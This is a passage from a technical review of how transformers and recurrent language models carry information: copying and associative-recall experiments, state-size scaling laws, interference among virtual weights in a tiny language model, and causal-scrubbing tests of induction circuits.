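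With a fixed budget, wider heads also mean fewer heads, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Two other versions of the smaller model come closer to isolating it, because they had equal numbers of heads and parameters. The version with 512 dimensions for queries and keys and 128 for values scored 37.8. The version with the reverse scored 31.3, no better than a model with 128 dimensions for everything. This suggests that the limit lay more in finding the right position than in carrying its content. The scores are averages of three training runs that varied by several points, and each 3-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

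## Copying and recall on synthetic tasks

Natural text is a poor measure of how much information a model carries from one token to another, because a good model can predict some of the text without carrying it. A random string of L tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from an alphabet of D symbols, contains exactly L log₂ D bits, and a model must carry all of them to reproduce the string. For 300 random letters, that is about 1,410 bits (300 × 4.7). Researchers mostly use random strings in two tasks: copying, in which the model repeats a whole string, and associative recall, in which it returns the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the input.

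### Copying by matching short runs

The standard induction circuit cannot copy a random string of letters. It looks for earlier occurrences of the present token, and in 300 random letters each letter occurs about 12 times, usually with a different successor. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy if it matches the last n tokens instead of only one. Their construction has four steps:

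1. Several heads in the first layer each average the tokens in a short window that ends at the present token. One head's window has one token, the next has two, and so on.
2. An MLP multiplies each average by its window length and subtracts neighbouring results. The sum of the last four tokens minus the sum of the last three, for example, leaves the token three places back.
3. Each position then holds a key, made of the n tokens before it, and a query, made of the n most recent tokens including itself.
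4. A head in the second layer attends to the earlier position whose key equals the present query, and copies the token there.

This is induction with a key of n tokens instead of one. It can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice, and the probability of that in a random string of length L over an alphabet of D letters is below L²/Dⁿ. For a string of 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, with n = 5, the bound is 0.8%. A string a thousand times as long needs five more letters in each key for the same guarantee, so the required width grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

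The label takes up room in the stream. In the construction, a key has n(⌈log₂ D⌉ + 3) entries, or 40 for runs of five letters and 95 for runs of five tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. A GPT-2 head has only 64 dimensions, too few for the 95-entry key, although a random projection could probably shorten it. Two runs that differ in one token also get similar scores, so the head needs the logarithmic scaling discussed above to keep its attention sharp.

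The method fails on strings with repeated runs. If the same five letters occur twice with different successors, both positions have the same key and receive the same attention, so the head copies an even mixture of the two successors. To find out how a trained transformer copies, Jelassi and colleagues took a model that had learned to copy random strings and tested it on strings with an inserted duplicate run. Duplicates of up to four letters barely affected accuracy, but duplicates of five or more lowered it. The model's accuracy also closely matched that of an ideal program that looks up runs of five.

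Bandwidth does not cause this failure, because two identical keys remain identical in a stream of any width. Width could matter indirectly by limiting how many consecutive tokens the key can hold, but the experiment did not vary width. The limit of five tokens may come from the number of heads. The best model had six heads with restricted windows, which is the number the construction needs for keys of five tokens.

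### Models with a fixed-size state

Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, update a fixed-size state with each new token instead of storing the tokens individually. When such a model starts to copy, its only information about the string is in that state, so a state of b bits can lead to at most 2ᵇ different outputs. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that the model can copy at most 2ᵇ of the Dᴸ possible strings. If the state is ten bits too small to distinguish all the strings, the model can copy at most one in 1,024 of them.

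The bound holds for any update rule and any number of parameters, but real states are large. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They therefore also trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings became longer, while a transformer with the restricted windows of the construction copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

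Limited memory cannot explain Mamba's failure here. The model had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 32 state entries per channel, so its state held at least 786,000 numbers, while 1,000 letters contain only 4,700 bits. Mamba had not learned a procedure that worked on longer strings.

Another pair of tests shows more directly when a fixed-size state is a handicap. The model received a string and a short run of tokens from it, and had to return the tokens that followed the run. The recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, because they had to store the whole string. They generalized perfectly when the run came first, since they could then ignore whatever did not match it.

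Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap in trained language models. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same text. Each model had to look up a number in a phone book supplied in the prompt. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models generally predicted text slightly better.

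### Associative recall and the price in state

Associative recall matters for ordinary language modelling too. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and others with gated convolutions, which combine tokens using filters fixed in the weights. They identified tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between the two kinds of model. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

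Earlier synthetic tests did not reveal the gap because they required only a single value and used a small vocabulary. *Zoology* introduced a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which the model reads a list of pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then has to give the values for several keys. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models solved it at a width of 64 for every sequence length from 64 to 512, while the gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the sequence length. Arora and colleagues attribute this mainly to the convolutions' fixed filters, which cannot adapt to the varying distance between a key and its repetition.

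To measure how recall depends on memory, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, trained six architectures at a range of state sizes. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always gave better recall. They also proved that, to solve MQAR, any model that reads its input in order needs a state whose size in bits grows in proportion to the input length. The theorem covers transformers because their key-value cache (the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens) counts as state.

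Their own architecture, Based, combines exact attention over the last 64 or so tokens with linear attention, a variant without softmax that compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size matrix. The results for models with about 1.3 billion parameters show what the cache buys and what it costs:

| Model | Perplexity on recall tokens | Perplexity on other tokens | Accuracy at extracting facts from documents (FDA) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
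|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.74 | 8.10 | 73.2% | 0.99 |
| Based | 1.87 | 8.26 | 24.4% | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 1.96 | 8.29 | 12.9% | 25.7 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The three models differ little in perplexity on either group of tokens, but the transformer extracts three times as many facts as Based. It also generates text about 25 times more slowly than Based.

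### The cache as a transformer's memory

If we count the cache as state, a transformer has far more state than the width of its residual stream suggests. GPT-2 small stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every one of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers per token. For a full context of 1,024 tokens, the cache holds about 18.9 million numbers, compared with 768 in the stream at any one position. A recurrent model has to select what to keep before later tokens show what is needed, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens through its cache. Narrowing the stream therefore does not by itself make a transformer lose earlier information, unless the cache is also compressed.

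In an informal experiment with toy transformers, a random event early in the input mattered for a while and then became irrelevant to all later predictions. Narrowing the residual stream did not remove the model's record of the event, probably because attention could recompute it from the context. Narrower models lost some outdated events, starting with the oldest, but only when several competed for space.

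The cache leaves some limits in place. A head in layer 20 can read only that layer's keys and values, which the model computed from the stream at that depth. Information that earlier layers have overwritten by then remains in those layers' caches, which only their own heads can read. Whatever a model retrieves must also fit into the stream at the position that needs it, together with the label and the query that located it.

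MQAR requires little of that position, because half of the 8,192 tokens are values and each answer is therefore only 12 bits. There still seems to be a minimum width. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on a single-query version with 32 pairs and the same vocabulary size. Attention models gave the right answer a probability of 1.9% at width 16 and 100% at width 32. But Based reached 21.8% at width 16, so the narrow stream cannot fully explain the attention model's failure.

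### How the comparison has changed

Some early results against recurrent models were partly due to poor tuning. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated the MQAR experiments in more than 3,000 training runs. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba and the convolutional model Hyena succeeded only in a narrow range that the *Zoology* search could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, although Hyena still fell behind at small widths.

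The state size needed for recall is now known fairly precisely. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, analysed a simplified Mamba layer whose state is a matrix of D by N numbers. For each fact, the layer adds the product of a value vector with D entries and a key vector with N entries. Reading the matrix with one key returns the right value plus interference from all the other facts. Each other fact contributes the overlap of two keys, about 1/√N, times the overlap of two values, about 1/√D. For F facts, these errors add up to about √(F/(ND)). For the right value to stand out among V vocabulary items despite this noise, the state size ND must grow in proportion to F log V. Koren and colleagues proved that no model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their law applies to facts supplied in the context, unlike Adler's capacity law, which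 covers relations stored in the weights.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found that single linear-attention layers recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers of state with a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Each value is 12 bits in the smaller vocabulary and 14 in the larger, so the constant is slightly under 0.4 bits per number in both cases. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs rose, as one would expect from growing interference.

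These experiments also come close to isolating bandwidth as a cause. When Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million but kept the state the same size, recall hardly changed. When they enlarged the state, recall rose in proportion. This is good evidence that limited capacity causes information loss in a recurrent state, but the result does not carry over directly to the residual stream of a transformer, which can also retrieve information from its cache.

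Even recurrent models often operate far below the limit. A single layer with the state size of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models learned to recall 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Yet a complete language model built from such layers, with the DeltaNet update rule, barely used this capacity. Given a 2,048-token passage twice in a row, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for a transformer. At 4,096 tokens it scored about 50%, no better than without the first copy. After further training on copying, the same model with the same state size scored 99.8%.

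That training lowered the model's accuracy on unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%. A milder method repeated some sentences in the ordinary training data and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. This closed the gap to a normally trained transformer on distant recall tokens but made language modelling slightly worse. Only 1.7% of the tokens in the data required such recall, which may be why ordinary training teaches it so poorly.

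The problem persists at larger scale. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. Linear models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model was right 68.2% of the time, while both transformers of that size were right more than 97% of the time. Each linear layer had a state of about a million numbers in which to store five names and years, so Allen-Zhu also considers a lack of capacity unlikely to explain the errors.

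A cache was not enough for the transformers either. A standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly when given 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, close to the longest context in its training. A version that also mixed each token directly with the three before it, and used a reduced form of position encoding, answered 93.1% correctly. Both had every birth year in the cache, but the standard model had not learned to find the right one reliably.

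### Equal scores from different circuits

Scores on a synthetic task can show that an architecture can recall and how much state it needs, but not which circuit it uses. Models with similar scores can work quite differently. In 2025, Arora and colleagues changed the key in the input so that the model lost the correct answer, then restored the original activation at one position at a time. In attention models, restoring it at the value token fully recovered the answer, as expected if the model uses the standard induction circuit, which copies information about the key to that token. In Mamba, restoring it there had almost no effect. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, usually moved the information to the next key in the list instead.

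Mamba's mechanism also depended on the task. Without its convolution, it could not learn ordinary associative recall. On a variant where keys and values were not always adjacent, it learned a two-layer induction mechanism like an attention model's. The finding that a transformer copies random letters by matching runs of five is therefore weak evidence about how a language model copies a name.

Language models may also compress more than these tasks require. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes retrieval heads that work in two stages, in both transformers and state-space models. A "gather" head summarizes a segment of the input, such as one answer to a multiple-choice question, in a single token's vector, and a later "aggregate" head reads the summaries. In MQAR, each stored value is one token. Width is more likely to matter when a whole segment has to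 pass through one position, and how much a single vector can hold is then a separate question.

### Recall in hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids, with a few layers of softmax attention among many recurrent or linear-attention layers. To test what each part stores, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let two hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, read a context and then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items with only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state, even for very short lists. With only the recurrent state, however, they mostly followed an instruction to answer in a certain language, which they almost never did with only the cache.

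Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could exaggerate these effects. Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. This result is compatible with the finding that recurrent layers can store thousands of pairs. In a hybrid, attention already does the look-up, so training may put little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it.

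The recurrent layers still take part in retrieval. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs and asked about one of the keys. In Qwen3.5-9B, they copied the output of one block of linear-attention layers at the final position into a second run with a different question. The model then answered the question from the first run in 97–99% of cases. The block determines the query that a later attention head uses to search the cache, so the request, but not the dictionary, passes through a single vector.

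Removing that block reduced the attention on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06 in the layer that normally finds it. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers recovered the value.

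## Reading every weight of a small network

Because different circuits can produce the same scores, some researchers look for a model's circuits directly in its weights. Virtual weights between features are useful for this because they are the same for every input. A complete table of them would resemble the model's source code. But when many connections pass through a narrow stream, some large entries in the table are by-products of compression and have no function.

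Suppose each of n features should affect only its own counterpart in a later layer, so the ideal table of connections has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the connections pass through d dimensions, the table has rank at most d. With ones on the diagonal, the squares of all its entries must then add up to at least n²/d. (The diagonal sums to n, which cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. At most d of these are nonzero, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The diagonal accounts for only n of this total, so the rest must come from entries that should be zero. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the total is at least 500, and the 9,900 unwanted entries have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

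For large n, this minimum approaches 1/√d, the same as the typical overlap of random directions. Training cannot remove the interference, but it can shift it to pairs of features that never occur together, where an unwanted connection does no harm. Some of the largest weights in a well-trained network may therefore be connections that don't matter.

### Compressing a known program

In a language model, nobody knows what the ideal table would be. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by building transformers from known programs. Its compiler produces transformer weights from programs written in RASP. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. The compiler gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, so the compiled models satisfy the lossless assumption exactly. The researchers then narrowed the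 stream to see what would change.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a variable called is_x, and an attention head averages the marks. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one each for is_x and the result. To compress it, Lindner and colleagues inserted a single matrix that maps the 14 dimensions to fewer dimensions at every write and back at every read. They froze all other weights and trained this matrix so that the compressed model would reproduce the original model's final answer and the output of every layer.

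With six dimensions, the model did the task essentially as well as with 14, and with fewer than six it did worse. Since only the width of the stream and the matrix leading into it changed, this is fairly direct evidence that a narrow stream can hurt performance. At eight dimensions, the three variables the task needs mostly had their own dimensions. The codes for irrelevant tokens had disappeared, and the codes for positions overlapped, which does little harm because only one position code is active at a time.

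A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the target position, and then moves the number there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original compiled model stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The compiled model gave each target position its own dimension, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a number along one dimension. An explanation of the compressed model based on its source code would therefore be wrong about how it stores the target position.

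### A toy model of interference weights

The Tracr experiments concern how variables share a stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, turned to the connections between them, in an informal note that they asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Their simplest network compresses a list of features x and then reconstructs it:

h = W x

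x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature was active 2% of the time. Its table of virtual weights is U = WᵀW. Ideally, U would be the identity matrix from the calculation above, so every nonzero entry off the diagonal is an interference weight.

For more complex networks, Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between the observed weights and the real weights, which are those the network would have had without compression. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero does not increase the loss, a measure of prediction error.

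The definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the compressed network has 0.7, the comparison with the ideal table counts 0.2 as interference. The loss test counts the whole weight as real if the network does better with it than without it. Only the loss test is practical in a trained language model, and it still takes a lot of compute because the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features.

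Retraining from a different random starting point also helps distinguish real weights from interference. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights of two such networks against each other, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In this network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. To make the problem harder, Olah and colleagues trained a second network, with only 16 dimensions, to imitate y = ReLU(A x + v), where A is a sparse table of connections among 128 features. About 200 of the second network's 16,384 virtual weights correspond to real connections. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers had seen similar overlap in a language model. However, they had to search for settings that reproduced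 it along with the other properties they wanted, and the combination did not last when they trained the network to convergence.

Another version had two groups of 100 features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. One would expect this if training moves interference to where it does no harm. A feature's largest weights may therefore connect it mainly to features that it never interacts with.

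In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the 16-dimensional network. Removing weights one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are absent, so they trained a method to rank all the weights together and kept only the highest-ranked. A suitable subset gave a lower loss than the full set, which confirms that the interference weights were jointly harmful. However, they could reproduce the original patterns consistently only by freezing the matrix that compresses the features. Freezing it gives the network less freedom to move interference out of the way, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm.

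### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss test to a one-layer transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four heads of 64 dimensions each. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of 1,024 positions.

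The neurons of an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP using units that are easier to interpret. They added the transcoder's error back so that the expanded model gave exactly the same output as the original. They then multiplied out every path between the 5,120 inputs (tokens and positions), the features and the logits (the scores for each possible next token).

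| Connection | Size of the table | Number of weights | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million | 256 |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million | 256 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 256 |
| Inputs to inputs, as attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million | 64 per head |
| Inputs to logits through a head | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million | 64 per head |
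| Inputs to features through a head | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million | 64 per head |

The tables contain about 331 million numbers, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model. These numbers cannot vary independently, because every table has a far lower rank than its size would allow.

The main example in the study is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in the training data in capitalized titles of academic papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output scores "E" highest. The direct path from the current token and position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

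### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two quantities to find out which weights matter. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Both are in nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. A 0.01 nat rise in loss means the correct token gets about 1% less probability on average.

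Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to the logit of a single token j, the formula is

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² · E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the source (1 when the token is present, 0 otherwise), p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. The factor p_j explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. Each time the source occurs, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.000002 nats. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.02, or 10,000 times as much.

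Helpfulness for the same kind of weight is

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + s w · (1 if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight moves probability from j to the other tokens. The other term is positive, but it applies only when j is correct. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the weight between them can only increase the loss. The increase is very small because the model gives "utions" a tiny probability there. If that probability were one in a million, a weight of 2 would add less than a millionth of a nat per occurrence.

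Turner and colleagues argue that this weight would not be large if the model had learned its virtual weights directly. The way training works supports their argument. Each time "IN" occurs in the training text, gradient descent slightly lowers the logits of every token that did not follow it. If each pair of tokens had its own weight, starting from zero, the weight for "IN" and "utions" could therefore only become negative. A large positive weight must come from parameters that the pair shares with other pairs, or be left over from the random starting weights. The study does not vary the width of the stream, so it does not directly show that extra dimensions would shrink the weight. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped.

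### Which weights matter

Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate the effectiveness of every virtual weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top of the list was made up of plausible continuations in capitals.

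In other cases, the largest weights were helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the logits of an East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. By contrast, a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

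A feature that responds to line breaks in code shows that large weights in a single table can mislead even without interference. Its largest positive inputs come from position embeddings, but these almost cancel with the position information it receives through attention. Their sum is roughly constant, so a token's position has little effect on the feature. Attention to nearby code activates it. Its most effective direct inputs are negative weights from spaces and tabs, which keep it from responding to those tokens as it does to line breaks.

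Nearly all of the most effective weights across the whole model were helpful. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. In each of the six tables, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, and below that hardly any weight affected the loss.

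Removing most of the model's virtual weights therefore has little effect on its loss. Removing the least effective 45% raised the loss on new text by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, about 4.9 less than if it gave every token the same probability. Choosing the weights to remove by size raised the loss much more at every level. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

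### Why no sparse circuit appeared

Removing interference was meant to leave few enough connections to read. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better measure of importance would probably not help much, because many of the weights lower the loss. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Even when Turner and colleagues counted only statistically significant cases, tens of percent were helpful.

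The proportion of helpful weights, nearly half, is a poor guide to how many belong to circuits the model has learned. Under the formula, a negative weight to a token that never follows the source is always slightly helpful, and a positive one is always slightly harmful. Interference with random signs would therefore be helpful about half the time.

The positive helpfulness values in the sample add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all the virtual weights, or about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% would account for 99%. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Reading those weights might be worthwhile if they were all easy to interpret, but finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. The estimate also adds up the effects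 of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

In the study, interference is a serious problem for someone reading the weights, because the largest connection from a common token can be one that is never useful. It matters much less for the model's predictions. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harmful effects in the sample add up to roughly 0.5 nats and the helpful ones to about 6. These totals are rough, since the model's actual gain over uniform guessing is 4.9 nats, but they suggest that interference does some harm and that the model's useful connections greatly outweigh it.

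The ACETYLCHOLINE example is evidence that a circuit read from one path can be wrong, but not that the model lost the information it needed, since "E" still received the highest total score. The odd results along the way may not all be interference, either. Turner and colleagues showed that the weight to "utions" is harmful, but they did not test the connections behind " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" in the same way.

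### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that the connections remain dense because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. The same computation can take many weights in one set of units and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. This rule takes a million weights in a table of tokens, and all of them may be helpful. It takes one weight in a table with one unit for each group. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, but they have not found a set of units that makes their model sparse. They note that their transcoder has several features with more than one meaning and that the four attention heads probably do too.

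One candidate is to divide up the parameters themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-one matrices. They trained these pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. Removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible, should leave the output almost unchanged. Some pieces span several attention heads, so a list of heads would not have revealed them. The pieces may be better units, but they still communicate through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the virtual weights between them.

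Another approach is to make the weights sparse during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that transformers with mostly zero weights had circuits for particular tasks roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Sparse training produces a different model instead of explaining an existing one. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which Drori found that such circuits can be small and easy to interpret but misrepresent how the model works.

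### What a one-layer model leaves out

To make their measurements as exact as possible, Turner and colleagues chose a model without normalization, the step by which most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. With normalization, a connection's effect depends on everything else in the stream, so a fixed virtual weight describes that effect only up to a factor that varies with the input. Measuring helpfulness took a lot of computation even for a model this small, and they say that neither of their measures scales well to frontier models, except for connections to the logits.

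The model also cannot contain the standard induction circuit, because it has only one layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes that circuit's matching step as a table of connections between features. Ideally, the table is roughly diagonal, like the one at the start of this section.

The same calculation therefore applies. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a head of 64 dimensions, if every token has a score of 1 with itself, the scores between different tokens have a root-mean-square of at least 0.125. The random projection described earlier comes close to this minimum, with a typical error of 0.13. Training can hardly reduce the average error, but it can shift the largest errors onto tokens that seldom compete for the same head's attention. Testing whether it does requires a model with at least two layers.

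## Tests of the standard induction story in trained models

Researchers at Redwood Research were the first to measure how much the standard induction circuit explains. They studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

### Running paths on the wrong text

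An explanation of a model's behaviour implies that some paths through the model don't matter. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, runs those paths on an unrelated text while the other paths still receive the original. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

In the "cat sat" example, the standard account implies that the induction head's query depends only on e(cat), its key at "sat" only on the previous-token head's label, and its value only on e(sat). To test the claim about queries, the researchers kept the current token's embedding but replaced the first-layer heads' output with their output from an unrelated text. They tested keys and values in a similar way.

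The researchers measured the loss only after certain tokens, chosen because a simple induction rule helps on average to predict what follows them. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads received an unrelated text through all their inputs, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, and an account scores 100% if its scrubbed model has the same loss as the intact model.

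The standard account scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Tested alone, the claim about values did well and the claim about queries did badly. The researchers then added paths to the account step by step:

| What the account allows | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Usual output of all first-layer heads for the relevant token | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
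| The last three tokens in keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three "same-token" heads run normally | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Same-token heads treated as attending only to the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account left out, among other things, a second route by which the same information reaches the induction heads. First-layer heads often attend to their own token and write a transformed copy of its embedding. The induction heads had apparently learned to use this copy along with the embedding itself. To test this, the researchers gave the first-layer heads the right token but took their attention weights from the unrelated text, so that any improvement had to come from where the heads usually attend regardless of the text. The score rose from 35% to 62%.

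Letting the keys and queries use the last three tokens raised it to 76%. The heads were therefore matching short runs of tokens as well as single tokens. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so when the model has to copy "ley", the two tokens before it already match an earlier occurrence of the name.

Three first-layer heads needed separate treatment because they attend to earlier copies of the present token, and attention weights taken from an unrelated text direct them to the wrong positions. When the researchers ran these three heads and the previous-token head normally, the score reached 91%, but this version reveals little about what the heads do. A more specific version relies on every copy of a token having the same embedding in the first layer, so that attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the present one. It scored 86%.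 Accounting for the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words raised this to the 89% quoted earlier.

These percentages don't measure information loss. A scrubbed query lacks information the head normally uses, but it also contains signals from the wrong text, which may disturb the match.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, applied a stricter measure to a model of the same design. They scored every token and counted any change in loss, up or down, as unexplained. Worse induction sometimes improves a prediction, and in an average these gains hide worse predictions on other tokens. In one article, "Newport Folk" came before another "Newport", and the model predicted "Folk" again, but the next word was "Jazz". A model with part of its induction removed did better on that word.

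By this measure, the standard account explained 28.2%. The figure rose to 48.6% after allowing for the first-layer heads' copies of the relevant token, and to 55.2% after also allowing for longer matches. Much of the remainder came from what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, a second behavior of one induction head. The head attends to certain earlier tokens, such as parts of names, because they tend to recur, even if the current token doesn't match anything. With parroting included, the account explained 73.5%.

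### Induction in a production model

In a large model, a label could come from many more places. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced induction in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt".

Their method is a larger version of the four-term expansion for "cat" and "sat". They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. If the query position has features q_1, q_2, … and the key position has k_1, k_2, …, then

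score = Σ_a Σ_b q_aᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) k_b + bias terms + error terms

up to the constant scaling, where the error terms cover whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features drew the attention.

Both steps of the standard account appeared on this prompt, but the heads used features that represent meaning. A group of heads copied information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side, rather than simply from looking one token back. At the second "Aunt", the heads that fetched "Sally" combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

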